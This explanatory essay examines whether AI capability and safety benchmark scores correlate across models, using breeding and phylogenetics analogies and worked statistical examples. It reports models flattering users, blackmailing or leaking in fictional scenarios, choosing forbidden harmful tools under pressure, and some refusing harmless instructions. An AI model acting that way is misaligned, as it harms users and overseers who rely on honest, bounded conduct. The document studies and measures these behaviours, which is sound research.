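| Coping with deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.815 | 0.745 |
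| Not favouring stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 | −0.316 |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.461 | −0.543 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that another model refines | HarmBench | −0.428 | −0.787 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.875 | −0.925 |

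Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. As an example of a high one, they cite the 0.815 correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. Among chat models, the twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capabilities score at between 0.615 and 0.897. Both user-preference benchmarks fall within that range, as do ETHICS, TruthfulQA and ANLI, so the correlations alone would not be enough to identify which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability.

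Other safety benchmarks correlate negatively with capability. WMDP does because it tests dangerous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues count correct answers against the model. The sycophancy result is more informative. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so greater capability did not always bring greater safety, even among released models.

Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS and the sycophancy test may differ because ETHICS measures knowledge and the sycophancy test measures propensity. Recognising that an act is wrong takes knowledge, which more capable models have more of, while flattering a user is a tendency. But they warn that such distinctions are unreliable until someone measures the correlation, and that a test of propensity could still track capability.

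The paper also reports generally similar findings for base models, except on jailbreaks. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation is −0.792 among base models but only −0.314 among chat models. This is likely because base models have had no refusal training, so they differ mostly in how competently they can write the harmful text. Chat models also differ in how their developers trained them to refuse, which has little to do with capability and weakens the correlation. If this explanation is right, the size of a cross-model correlation depends partly on what developers do after pretraining.

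The scoring rule can affect the correlation as much as the trait does. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence, while another gets 90% right and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second, more accurate model has a better (lower) score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

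Root mean squared calibration error, unlike the Brier score, leaves out accuracy. With both measures flipped so that higher is better, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with the accuracy of chat models on a general knowledge test, while the calibration error had a correlation of 0.201. They add that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model but mislead across models. When accuracy barely changes, most of the change in the Brier score comes from calibration.

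### Does one dimension still describe capability?

The 2024 study covered only models that predate the reasoning models released from late 2024 onwards. Several newer analyses have tested whether capability benchmarks still correlate, but none included safety benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as another maths test would. This agreement motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale even when they were released too far apart for one benchmark to compare them.

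Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data underlying the index. The first component captured about half the variance, less than in the 2024 study, and all its weights were positive. A much smaller component, which was borderline significant, had positive weights on tests of agents that carry out tasks on a computer and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

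Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a single dimension accounts for so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers fund work on every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths.

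The developer in the opening case plans several weeks of training on maths and programming. In a deep world, this training would improve other abilities as well. In a contingent world, it might improve only those two, even if all abilities correlate strongly across released models. It is uncertain for the same reason whether the training would change a safety trait that correlates with capability.

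Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked how the common dimension changed over time across 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Many scores are missing because developers stop running old benchmarks and older models predate new ones. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. On four benchmarks, the share varied by period.

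| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to a time when every laboratory followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, and the fall to specialisation in reasoning, coding and tool use. But the numbers of models are very small, and a test comparing the components with those in randomly shuffled data never confirmed a second dimension. Benchmark saturation could also cause a fall. When the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, the small differences that remain are partly noise, and its correlation with other benchmarks weakens.

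Krakauer also subtracts the common component from the five benchmarks and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that models trade one skill against another, but the arithmetic alone would produce an average close to that value. When the component weights all benchmarks almost equally, each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, so a model above its expected level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal remaining variance, the average correlation would be −0.25. The pairs that stay positive may still be informative, such as competition maths and graduate-level science, which correlate at 0.59.

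### Why a sample that spans years inflates correlations

Nearly all models from 2025 outscore those from 2019 on nearly any test. In a sample that includes both, any two benchmarks will therefore rank the models in much the same order, even if they rank models released in the same month differently. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks with sparse data over a wide range of dates will show higher correlations for this reason. One of the 15 benchmarks, which measures how long a task an AI can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

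Krakauer estimated the size of the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. Date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, with the lowest share on a test of school maths problems and the highest on a test of graduate-level science. After he subtracted these trends from the five benchmarks, the average correlation between them fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The raw figures therefore overstated the common dimension, but most of it remained. Among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on the others.

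Release date can produce a correlation between capability and safety in the same way that good feed produced one in the invented flock, by making hens both heavier and more productive. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variance in capability and, because companies add more refusal training every year, 40% of the variance in refusal rates. Capability then correlates with date at 0.77, the square root of 0.60, and refusal correlates with date at 0.63. If nothing else connects capability and refusal, they will correlate with each other at 0.77 × 0.63, or about 0.49. In this example, extra maths training would not change how often a model refuses.

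Model size, like release date, can produce correlations between capability and safety scores. Eight of the 26 chat models in the 2024 study are from the Qwen 1.5 family and range from half a billion to 110 billion weights. Across the base models, the capabilities score correlated at 0.965 with training compute. The smallest models were bad at nearly everything, including recognising moral norms and avoiding misconceptions. A sample with such a wide range of sizes will show strong correlations between capability and any benchmark that requires some basic competence.

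A researcher can reduce the effect by subtracting the trend, as Krakauer did, or by comparing only models released within a few months of each other. The second option leaves fewer models, with smaller differences between them, so the coefficients are noisier.

### Safety traits in newer models

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure the tendency to do harm separately from the ability to do it. They gave an AI agent a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool. Because both tools are easy to use, an agent can't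 get a good safety score just by being incompetent.

The twelve models averaged 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sehwag and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between the models' Arena ratings and safety, and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity.

Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, a coefficient of 0.10 from a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6. The Arena rating is also an imperfect measure of capability, since it correlated at only 0.621 with the capabilities score in 2024. Still, the result rules out a correlation as strong as the one Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS. It also fits their suggestion about knowledge and propensity, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked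 the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail or leak more often.

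The correlation can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues scored the answers on both kinds of record, the result correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. When they counted only the safe records that each model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16 for the same answers from the same 20 models. These correlations can also change a great deal with the choice of models.

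A larger comparison suggests that safety is not a single trait that capability could correlate with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly across concepts as within them, much as Epoch AI found. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly with each other, so whether more capable models refuse more may depend on the refusal benchmark used.

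### What the correlation supports

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability across models may not measure anything separate from capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. For example, BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes questions that give the model enough information to answer correctly. Among chat models, scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.768 with the capabilities score. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. They note that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

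Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

Ren and colleagues forecast that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates highly with capability, the property "will likely be improved in more capable models, even if current models struggle". They advise safety researchers to work instead on problems that will remain as models grow. They also write that developers can raise scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and similar benchmarks just by making models more capable or pretraining them with more computation.

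This forecast about future releases is reasonable if the next models differ from today's in the same ways that today's large models differ from small ones, including the post-training that their makers add. It does not cover what happens when a developer trains one finished model further on maths, and Ren and colleagues trained no models to test that. Their data do not justify the word "simply", because the models they compare differ in many ways besides capability. They are also cautious about safety as a whole, and say in one heading that "Increasing capabilities does not improve safety", since the same progress that makes models more truthful also gives them more knowledge that is useful for weapons.

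A correlation between capability and safety across models can nearly disappear when each model is compared with itself across languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages, giving 100 combinations of model and language. Higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU were associated with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. A model that scored better in a language than those averages would predict was therefore no harder to attack in that language. Nearly all of the original correlation came from differences between models and between languages.

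Ren and colleagues consider requiring researchers to hold the model constant when testing a safety method, but they expect that researchers under pressure to improve their scores will ignore such a rule. They prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability. They also recommend remeasuring the correlations whenever developers adopt new training techniques, much as Bohren and colleagues advised breeders to do.

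## Why lineages can differ from one another in the opposite direction to change within them

In *XL-SafetyBench*, the correlation between capability and safety nearly disappeared within each model. It could also have reversed, as it does in these three invented lineages, each with three successive checkpoints. Each cell gives the capability score followed by the safety score.

| Lineage | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Average |
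|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 43 | 30, 40 | 35, 37 | 30, 40 |
| B | 45, 63 | 50, 60 | 55, 57 | 50, 60 |
| C | 65, 83 | 70, 80 | 75, 77 | 70, 80 |

Every step of training raises capability by 5 points and lowers safety by 3, so the correlation within each lineage is −1. But at every stage, lineage C scores higher than B on both traits, and B scores higher than A, so the correlation over all nine checkpoints is about +0.92. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

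To see where the +0.92 comes from, we can split each checkpoint's distance from the overall average (50, 60) into the lineage's distance from the overall average and the checkpoint's distance from its lineage's average. The early checkpoint of lineage A is 25 points below the overall average on capability, because the lineage is 20 below and the checkpoint is 5 below its lineage. On safety it is 17 points below, because the lineage is 20 below and the checkpoint is 3 above its lineage.

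The covariance multiplies the two traits' distances for each checkpoint and adds up the products. The products that mix a lineage's distance with a checkpoint's distance cancel, because the distances within a lineage always add up to zero. This leaves

total covariance = between-lineage covariance + within-lineage covariance

The variances split the same way. The table gives the sums without dividing them by the number of checkpoints, which does not affect the correlation.

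| Sum over nine checkpoints | Between lineages | Within lineages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, capability | 2,400 | 150 | 2,550 |
| Squared distances, safety | 2,400 | 54 | 2,454 |
| Products of the two distances | 2,400 | −90 | 2,310 |

The pooled correlation is 2,310 / √(2,550 × 2,454) ≈ 0.92. The between-lineage part contributes 0.96, and the perfect negative correlation within lineages subtracts only 0.04.

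Suppose the developer of lineage B trains its late checkpoint further, until it gains another 5 points of capability. The pooled slope is 2,310 / 2,550, or 0.91 points of safety per point of capability, which predicts that the safety score will rise by about 4.5 points, to 61.5. But if the lineage continues as before, its own slope of −90 / 150, or −0.6, means the score will fall by 3 points, to 54.

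Outsiders usually see only the version that each developer releases. If those are the late checkpoints, they lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, and the forecast becomes a gain of 5. Testing more developers would make the estimate of this slope more precise, but the slope would still describe how developers differ.

The sign of the pooled correlation also depends on which lineages are in the sample. If the three lineage averages were (48, 58), (50, 60) and (52, 62), and training had the same effect as before, the pooled correlation would be −0.57. A set of similar models from one year could therefore give a negative correlation and a set spanning several years a positive one, even if training had the same effect on safety in both. The trends between and within lineages can also agree. If further training improves safety for the same reasons that some developers' models are safer than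 others', the cross-model slope is a reasonable forecast of its effect.

### Budgets and shares

Biologists have a standard explanation for this pattern. In real populations, traits that compete for an animal's limited energy are often positively correlated, even though spending more on one should leave less for the other. In 1986 van Noordwijk and de Jong explained this by separating how much energy an animal acquires from how it allocates that energy. Animals that find far more food than others can do better on both traits.

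The same arithmetic can illustrate how AI developers might differ. Suppose a developer spends a share a of its budget B on capability and the rest on safety. Each trait equals the amount spent on it, so capability is aB and safety is (1 − a)B. Across developers, the budget has mean μ and variance σ². The share has mean m and variance v, and it is independent of the budget.

The covariance is the average of the product of the two traits minus the product of their averages. The average of a(1 − a) is m(1 − m) − v, and the average of B² is μ² + σ², so the average product is [m(1 − m) − v](μ² + σ²). The product of the averages is m(1 − m)μ². Subtracting gives

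Cov = m(1 − m)σ² − v(μ² + σ²)

Differences in budget make the first term larger, because a developer with a larger budget can spend more on both traits. Differences in how developers divide their budgets make the second term larger. Suppose the average budget is 10 and the average share spent on capability is 0.7, with a variance of 0.01, so that most developers spend between 60% and 80% of their budget on capability.

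| | Unequal budgets (σ = 4) | Similar budgets (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First term, m(1 − m)σ² | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| Second term, v(μ² + σ²) | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Covariance | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| Correlation | +0.45 | −0.62 |

The covariance changes sign when σ is about 2.2, and also when budgets grow enough. With an average budget of 20 and σ still at 4, the second term rises to 4.16 and the covariance falls to −0.8.

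In every column, a developer that moves one unit of a fixed budget from safety to capability gains one unit of capability and loses one unit of safety. A developer that raises one more unit of money and keeps capability's share of the budget at 0.7 gains 0.7 units of capability and 0.3 units of safety. A developer can't tell from the cross-model correlation which of these changes it is about to make.

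This illustration uses invented budgets and shares, and it assumes that every unit of spending helps one trait at the other's expense. Some training may help both, for example if models that follow instructions better also follow safety instructions better.

*Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits* (Worley, Houle and Barrett, 2003) extended the biological model to decisions made in sequence. In its simulation, a plant or animal first divides its resources between growth and reproduction, then divides the reproductive share between two traits, such as the size and number of its offspring. Variation in the first decision acts like variation in the budget for the second. When variation in the first decision was ten times as large as variation in the second, selection initially moved size and number in the same direction, even where it favoured an increase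 in one and a decrease in the other. When it was a tenth as large, the trade-off appeared at once.

Worley and colleagues left environmental variation out of their model, so the positive correlations it produced were genetic. This makes their result more troubling for breeders than the invented flock of hens, where a good estimate of the genetic correlation would have predicted the right direction of change. In their model, the genetic correlation correctly predicts the first few generations but not the later trade-off.

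Worley and colleagues simulated how soon this happens when a breeder selects on one of the two competing traits and keeps the top 15% each generation. If variation in the first decision was less than three times that in the second, the unselected trait generally began to fall within 20 generations, and sometimes within five. With larger ratios it took longer. The unselected trait falls because selection also raises the amount that goes to reproduction, which corresponds to μ in the formula above, so the negative second term grows.

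Breeding experiments have found trade-offs in some cases but not others. In two plant species, selection revealed a trade-off between the size and number of flowers after only two or three generations. In fruit flies, seven generations of selection on egg size revealed no trade-off between the size and number of eggs, although comparisons among species suggest that this trade-off is common.

### Relatives are not independent data

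A correlation over many models can also look more certain than it is. Standard tests assume that each data point is an independent draw. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) that species break this assumption, because closely related species resemble each other through their common ancestor.

In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that changed at random and independently of each other. Because the two groups' ancestors happened to differ on both traits, the 40 points formed two clusters, and a standard regression found a significant slope (p < 0.05), although there was none within either cluster. He calculated that the data amounted to closer to 3 independent points than 40. Using ranks helped little, since Spearman's coefficient was still nearly significant (p < 0.065).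 Picking species at random doesn't help either, because a random sample from two clusters still contains two clusters.

Sets of AI models have the same problem. The eight Qwen 1.5 models in the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues probably share much of their data and training recipe, so they provide less evidence than eight models from eight developers would.

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives, which he called independent contrasts. In an invented example, models K1 and K2 descend from one ancestor and score (40, 50) and (44, 46), while L1 and L2 descend from another and score (64, 74) and (68, 70).

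1. Subtract K1 from K2, which gives +4 on capability and −4 on safety. This contrast depends only on what happened after K1 and K2 separated, so nothing in the history of L1 and L2 affects it.
2. Replace K1 and K2 with an estimate of their ancestor. When both branches are equally long, the estimate is their average, (42, 48). Otherwise the model on the shorter branch gets more weight.
3. Do the same for L1 and L2. The contrast is again +4 and −4, and the estimated ancestor is (66, 72).
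4. Subtract one ancestor from the other, which gives +24 and +24.
5. Divide each contrast by the standard deviation expected for it, since traits have more time to drift apart along longer branches. Suppose this is 2 for the recent contrasts and 4 for the older one.

The four models now give three contrasts, (2, −2), (2, −2) and (6, 6). Each contrast has an expected value of zero, so the correlation formula does not subtract a mean. The products sum to 28 and the squares sum to 44 for each trait, so the correlation is 28/44 ≈ 0.64, compared with 0.95 for the original four points.

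The 0.64 figure still mixes two opposite patterns. Both recent contrasts are negative, and the contrast at the old split between the K and L models is positive. A contrast summarises how much a trait changed across one branching point, as LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains, so a researcher can look at recent and old splits separately. Felsenstein also noted that the slope between two traits often seems to change with the level of classification. A developer planning a few weeks of training would learn more from the recent splits.

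The full method requires the family tree, the lengths of its branches and a model of how traits change. Felsenstein assumed Brownian motion, in which each trait changes in small random steps. He had doubts about this, partly because the same conditions can push separate lineages in the same direction. Brownian motion fits AI training worse, since developers aim for particular benchmark scores and often adopt new techniques at about the same time. Many developers also don't publish which model descends from which. Where the tree is uncertain, Felsenstein suggested comparing only pairs that are clearly close relatives, such as two seals or two bats, and counting how often both traits differ in the same direction. This discards at least half of the data.

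Even perfect contrasts would not measure a genetic correlation. In Felsenstein's example, cold weather favours large, dark animals and warm weather favours small, light ones, so size and colour would change together even if they shared no genes. Similarly, capability and refusals could rise together in contrasts between AI models just because both rise with release date.

When a developer has kept the parent checkpoint, a researcher can measure the parent's scores instead of estimating them, then subtract them from the scores of the model trained from it.

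### Comparisons among sibling models

Most published evidence comes from comparing sibling models. This removes some of the differences between developers, but it does not show how one set of weights changes with further training.

Wang and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of pooled and within-developer correlations. Across 21 models, their capability score had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09). When they enlarged the set to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16 (−0.54 to +0.22). Both intervals include zero. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The table shows how the correlations differ between organisations.

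| Organisation | Models | Capability and avoiding misaligned acts | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| All models pooled | 40 or 41 | −0.16 | +0.34 |

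The average correlations within organisations are close to the pooled ones, so this evidence does not show a general reversal like the one in the invented lineages. However, the more knowledgeable models were less likely to blackmail or leak at OpenAI and Anthropic, and more likely to at the other four organisations. Each organisation's figure is based on very few models. If the traits were unrelated, four models would still rank in exactly opposite order on them, as Mistral's did, one time in 24.

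The developer seems to matter more than the capability score. Among three models with similar scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided misaligned acts 99% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated that differences between organisations accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding misaligned acts and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. They caution that these associations do not show that the organisation causes the difference.

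None of the correlations in the table describes a single lineage. OpenAI's models, for example, include GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which are separate networks. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion weights, so they may share a base, though equal size doesn't establish that. From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, accuracy on a test of graduate-level science rose from 46.7% to 50.0%, and safety on AgentHarm fell from 0.78 to 0.39. Because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, part of the fall could reflect greater competence.

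*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. A judge model scored 15 models' advice from 1 to 5 on several scales. One, called Capability after the economist Amartya Sen's use of the word, measures whether the person could actually do what the model recommends. This is a narrower ability than the general capability scores discussed so far measure. Another scale measures whether following the advice would be safe. The pooled correlation between these two scales is strong, but it overstates the relationship between sibling models.

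Across the 15 models, the published averages for safety and usable advice have a Pearson correlation of 0.92, and safety rises by 0.47 points for each point of usable advice. The table compares this slope with the actual differences between siblings.

| Siblings | Gain in usable advice | Change in safety predicted by the slope | Actual change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | +0.33 | −0.09 |
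| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | +1.42 | +0.67 | +0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.09 |

In all five cases, safety increased less than the slope predicts, if at all, and between the two Claude models it fell slightly. Much of the pooled correlation comes from the four weakest models, which form a separate cluster at the bottom of both scales, like one of Felsenstein's groups. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.65. The same judge also scored both traits from the same answers, so its general impression of an answer could make the traits look more closely related than they are. The models are again separate releases, and the comparison doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 was developed from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the small fall in safety is not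 evidence that further training made a model less safe.

Safety can also both rise and fall over successive releases, which a single correlation would hide. For *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Patrick Keough sent 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement to eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini. A judge rated how far each answer went to please the user, from 1 to 5. Subtracting each score from 6, so that higher is safer, gives averages of 4.10 for Gemini 2.0, 3.36 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.99 for Gemini 3.0 when the models had no extra instructions. If each generation was more capable than the last, safety fell and then mostly recovered as capability rose.

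The effect of size also changed between generations. Averaged over all the conditions Keough tested, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.06 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.29. In the next generation, the Pro models scored slightly higher than the Flash models, at 4.54 against 4.47. Keough did not measure capability, so generation and size are only proxies for it. The releases also do not form one lineage, because Pro and Flash models of different sizes cannot be checkpoints of the same network.

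Two details make the Gemini figures harder to interpret. First, the main judge was one of the eight models and received the best score. Keough found that it graded about half a point more strictly than an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, and that this gap was similar for all three generations. Second, a short instruction to put truth before agreement raised the average score across all models from 3.79 to 4.84 without any training. That increase is larger than the difference between any two generations.

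Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of model family. They gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. A response counted as safe if a judge found no violation of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, 45.6% of responses were safe, and families ranged from 86.5% for Claude to 19.3% for Llama.

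Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 models with public weights, predicting each model's violation rate from its size and release date and allowing each of four families its own starting level. The violation rate fell by 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and by 13.0 points for each standard deviation increase in release date. The estimated variation between the families' starting levels was zero. They read this as a sign that size and date explain most of the differences between families, but call it suggestive because there were only four families.

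This analysis includes a term for model families but does not isolate change within them. When the estimated variation between the families' starting levels is zero, the calculation reduces to an ordinary regression on all 45 models, and its slopes mix differences between families with differences within them. Size and release date are also only proxies for capability. Even a slope estimated strictly within families would describe differences between models of different sizes and ages, not changes in one model as training continues.

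The study's pooled and family figures differ most clearly on refusals. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and counted how often the models refused the harmless version. Across all 72 models, safety and willingness to carry out harmless instructions were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10, but the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

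The acquisition and allocation model may explain this. Families may differ in how well their models tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, which would improve both measures, much as a larger budget does. Models within a family may differ more in how cautious their developer made them, and more cautious models refuse more of both kinds of instruction. Seven siblings per family are too few to confirm this, and comparing them does not show how any one model changes during further training.

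Part of the study comes close to following lineages, because 14 of the models were made by further training general-purpose models on medical material. Seven of these medical models were safer than their general-purpose counterparts. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models, made from Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, made from Llama 3.1, was less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

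## What a model passes on to the models trained from it

A hen passes on her genes but not the good feed that made her heavy. To apply a breeder's reasoning to language models, we need to know what plays the part of the genes. When a developer trains a model further, the weights are the obvious candidate, because the new model starts from them. When a developer starts from fresh random weights instead, the new model can still resemble the last one because the developer reuses data, reward signals and training methods.

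### Weights and recipes

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether language models inherit cognitive biases, errors of judgement they share with people, through their weights. The researchers fine-tuned models on each other's instruction data, the example answers that teach a model to follow requests. Models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so each model inherited most of its biases through its pretrained weights.

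Other traits mostly appear later in training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how easily cues in the prompt sway a model's answer. Most base models rarely followed these cues, and susceptibility to them came largely from alignment tuning. Researchers therefore have to measure inheritance separately for each trait.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models mentioned goblins more and more over several generations. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors involving creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward signal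 and filtered creature words out of its training data.

A model can also pass on traits through the text it writes. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some preference, such as a love of cats, writes number sequences that never mention it, and a "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquires the same preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's preference for one colour can raise the student's preference for a different colour more than for the teacher's preferred one. It is unclear how general subliminal learning is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

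### The twin study

Chang and colleagues used their twin models to separate inheritance through weights from the effects of a shared data recipe, meaning a dataset with its filtering and mixing choices. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 recipes, which gave 75 base models with a billion weights each. They then trained each base model for safety twice, which gave 150 models.

A model's refusal profile is the list of its refusal rates on the 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of models. Each rate comes from only 20 responses, so even two identical models would have a raw correlation below 1. To correct for this, they estimated each model's reliability by comparing its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and divided each raw correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. For twins from the main data recipe,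 a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of around 0.945 gave a corrected correlation of about 0.984.

| Pair of models | What they share besides safety training | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Two runs on one recipe | Data recipe | 0.811 |
| Two recipes | Neither | 0.779 |

Even models from different recipes correlate at 0.779, since some prompts get past nearly any model. Moving from twins to separate runs on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, twins correlated most, followed by separate runs on the same data and then models from different recipes. Comparing profiles also identified a model's twin among models from all 75 runs every time.

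The labelling model could have made twins look more similar than they are. It often mistook refusals for non-refusals, and twins write nearly identical responses, so it might have made the same mistakes on both. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for twins than for separate runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was 0.203 with the labelling model's labels for the same responses.

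### How often a model fails and on which prompts

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training.

The two results are compatible because a correlation between profiles doesn't depend on each profile's average. The table shows the refusal rates (%) of three invented models on four prompts.

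| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run on recipe A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Second run on recipe A | 30 | 10 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Run on recipe B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The two runs on recipe A refuse equally often, but their profiles correlate at only 0.6. The run on recipe B refuses more often, and its profile correlates perfectly with that of the first run on recipe A. In the real data, a model's refusal rates have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across prompts, while the recipes' average rates have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. A recipe that shifts the rate on every prompt by a few points hardly changes the profile.

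The variance shares are less certain than the profile correlations. The 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues switched to a second labelling model, the shares became 23% for the recipe, 49% for the run and 28% for the order of examples.

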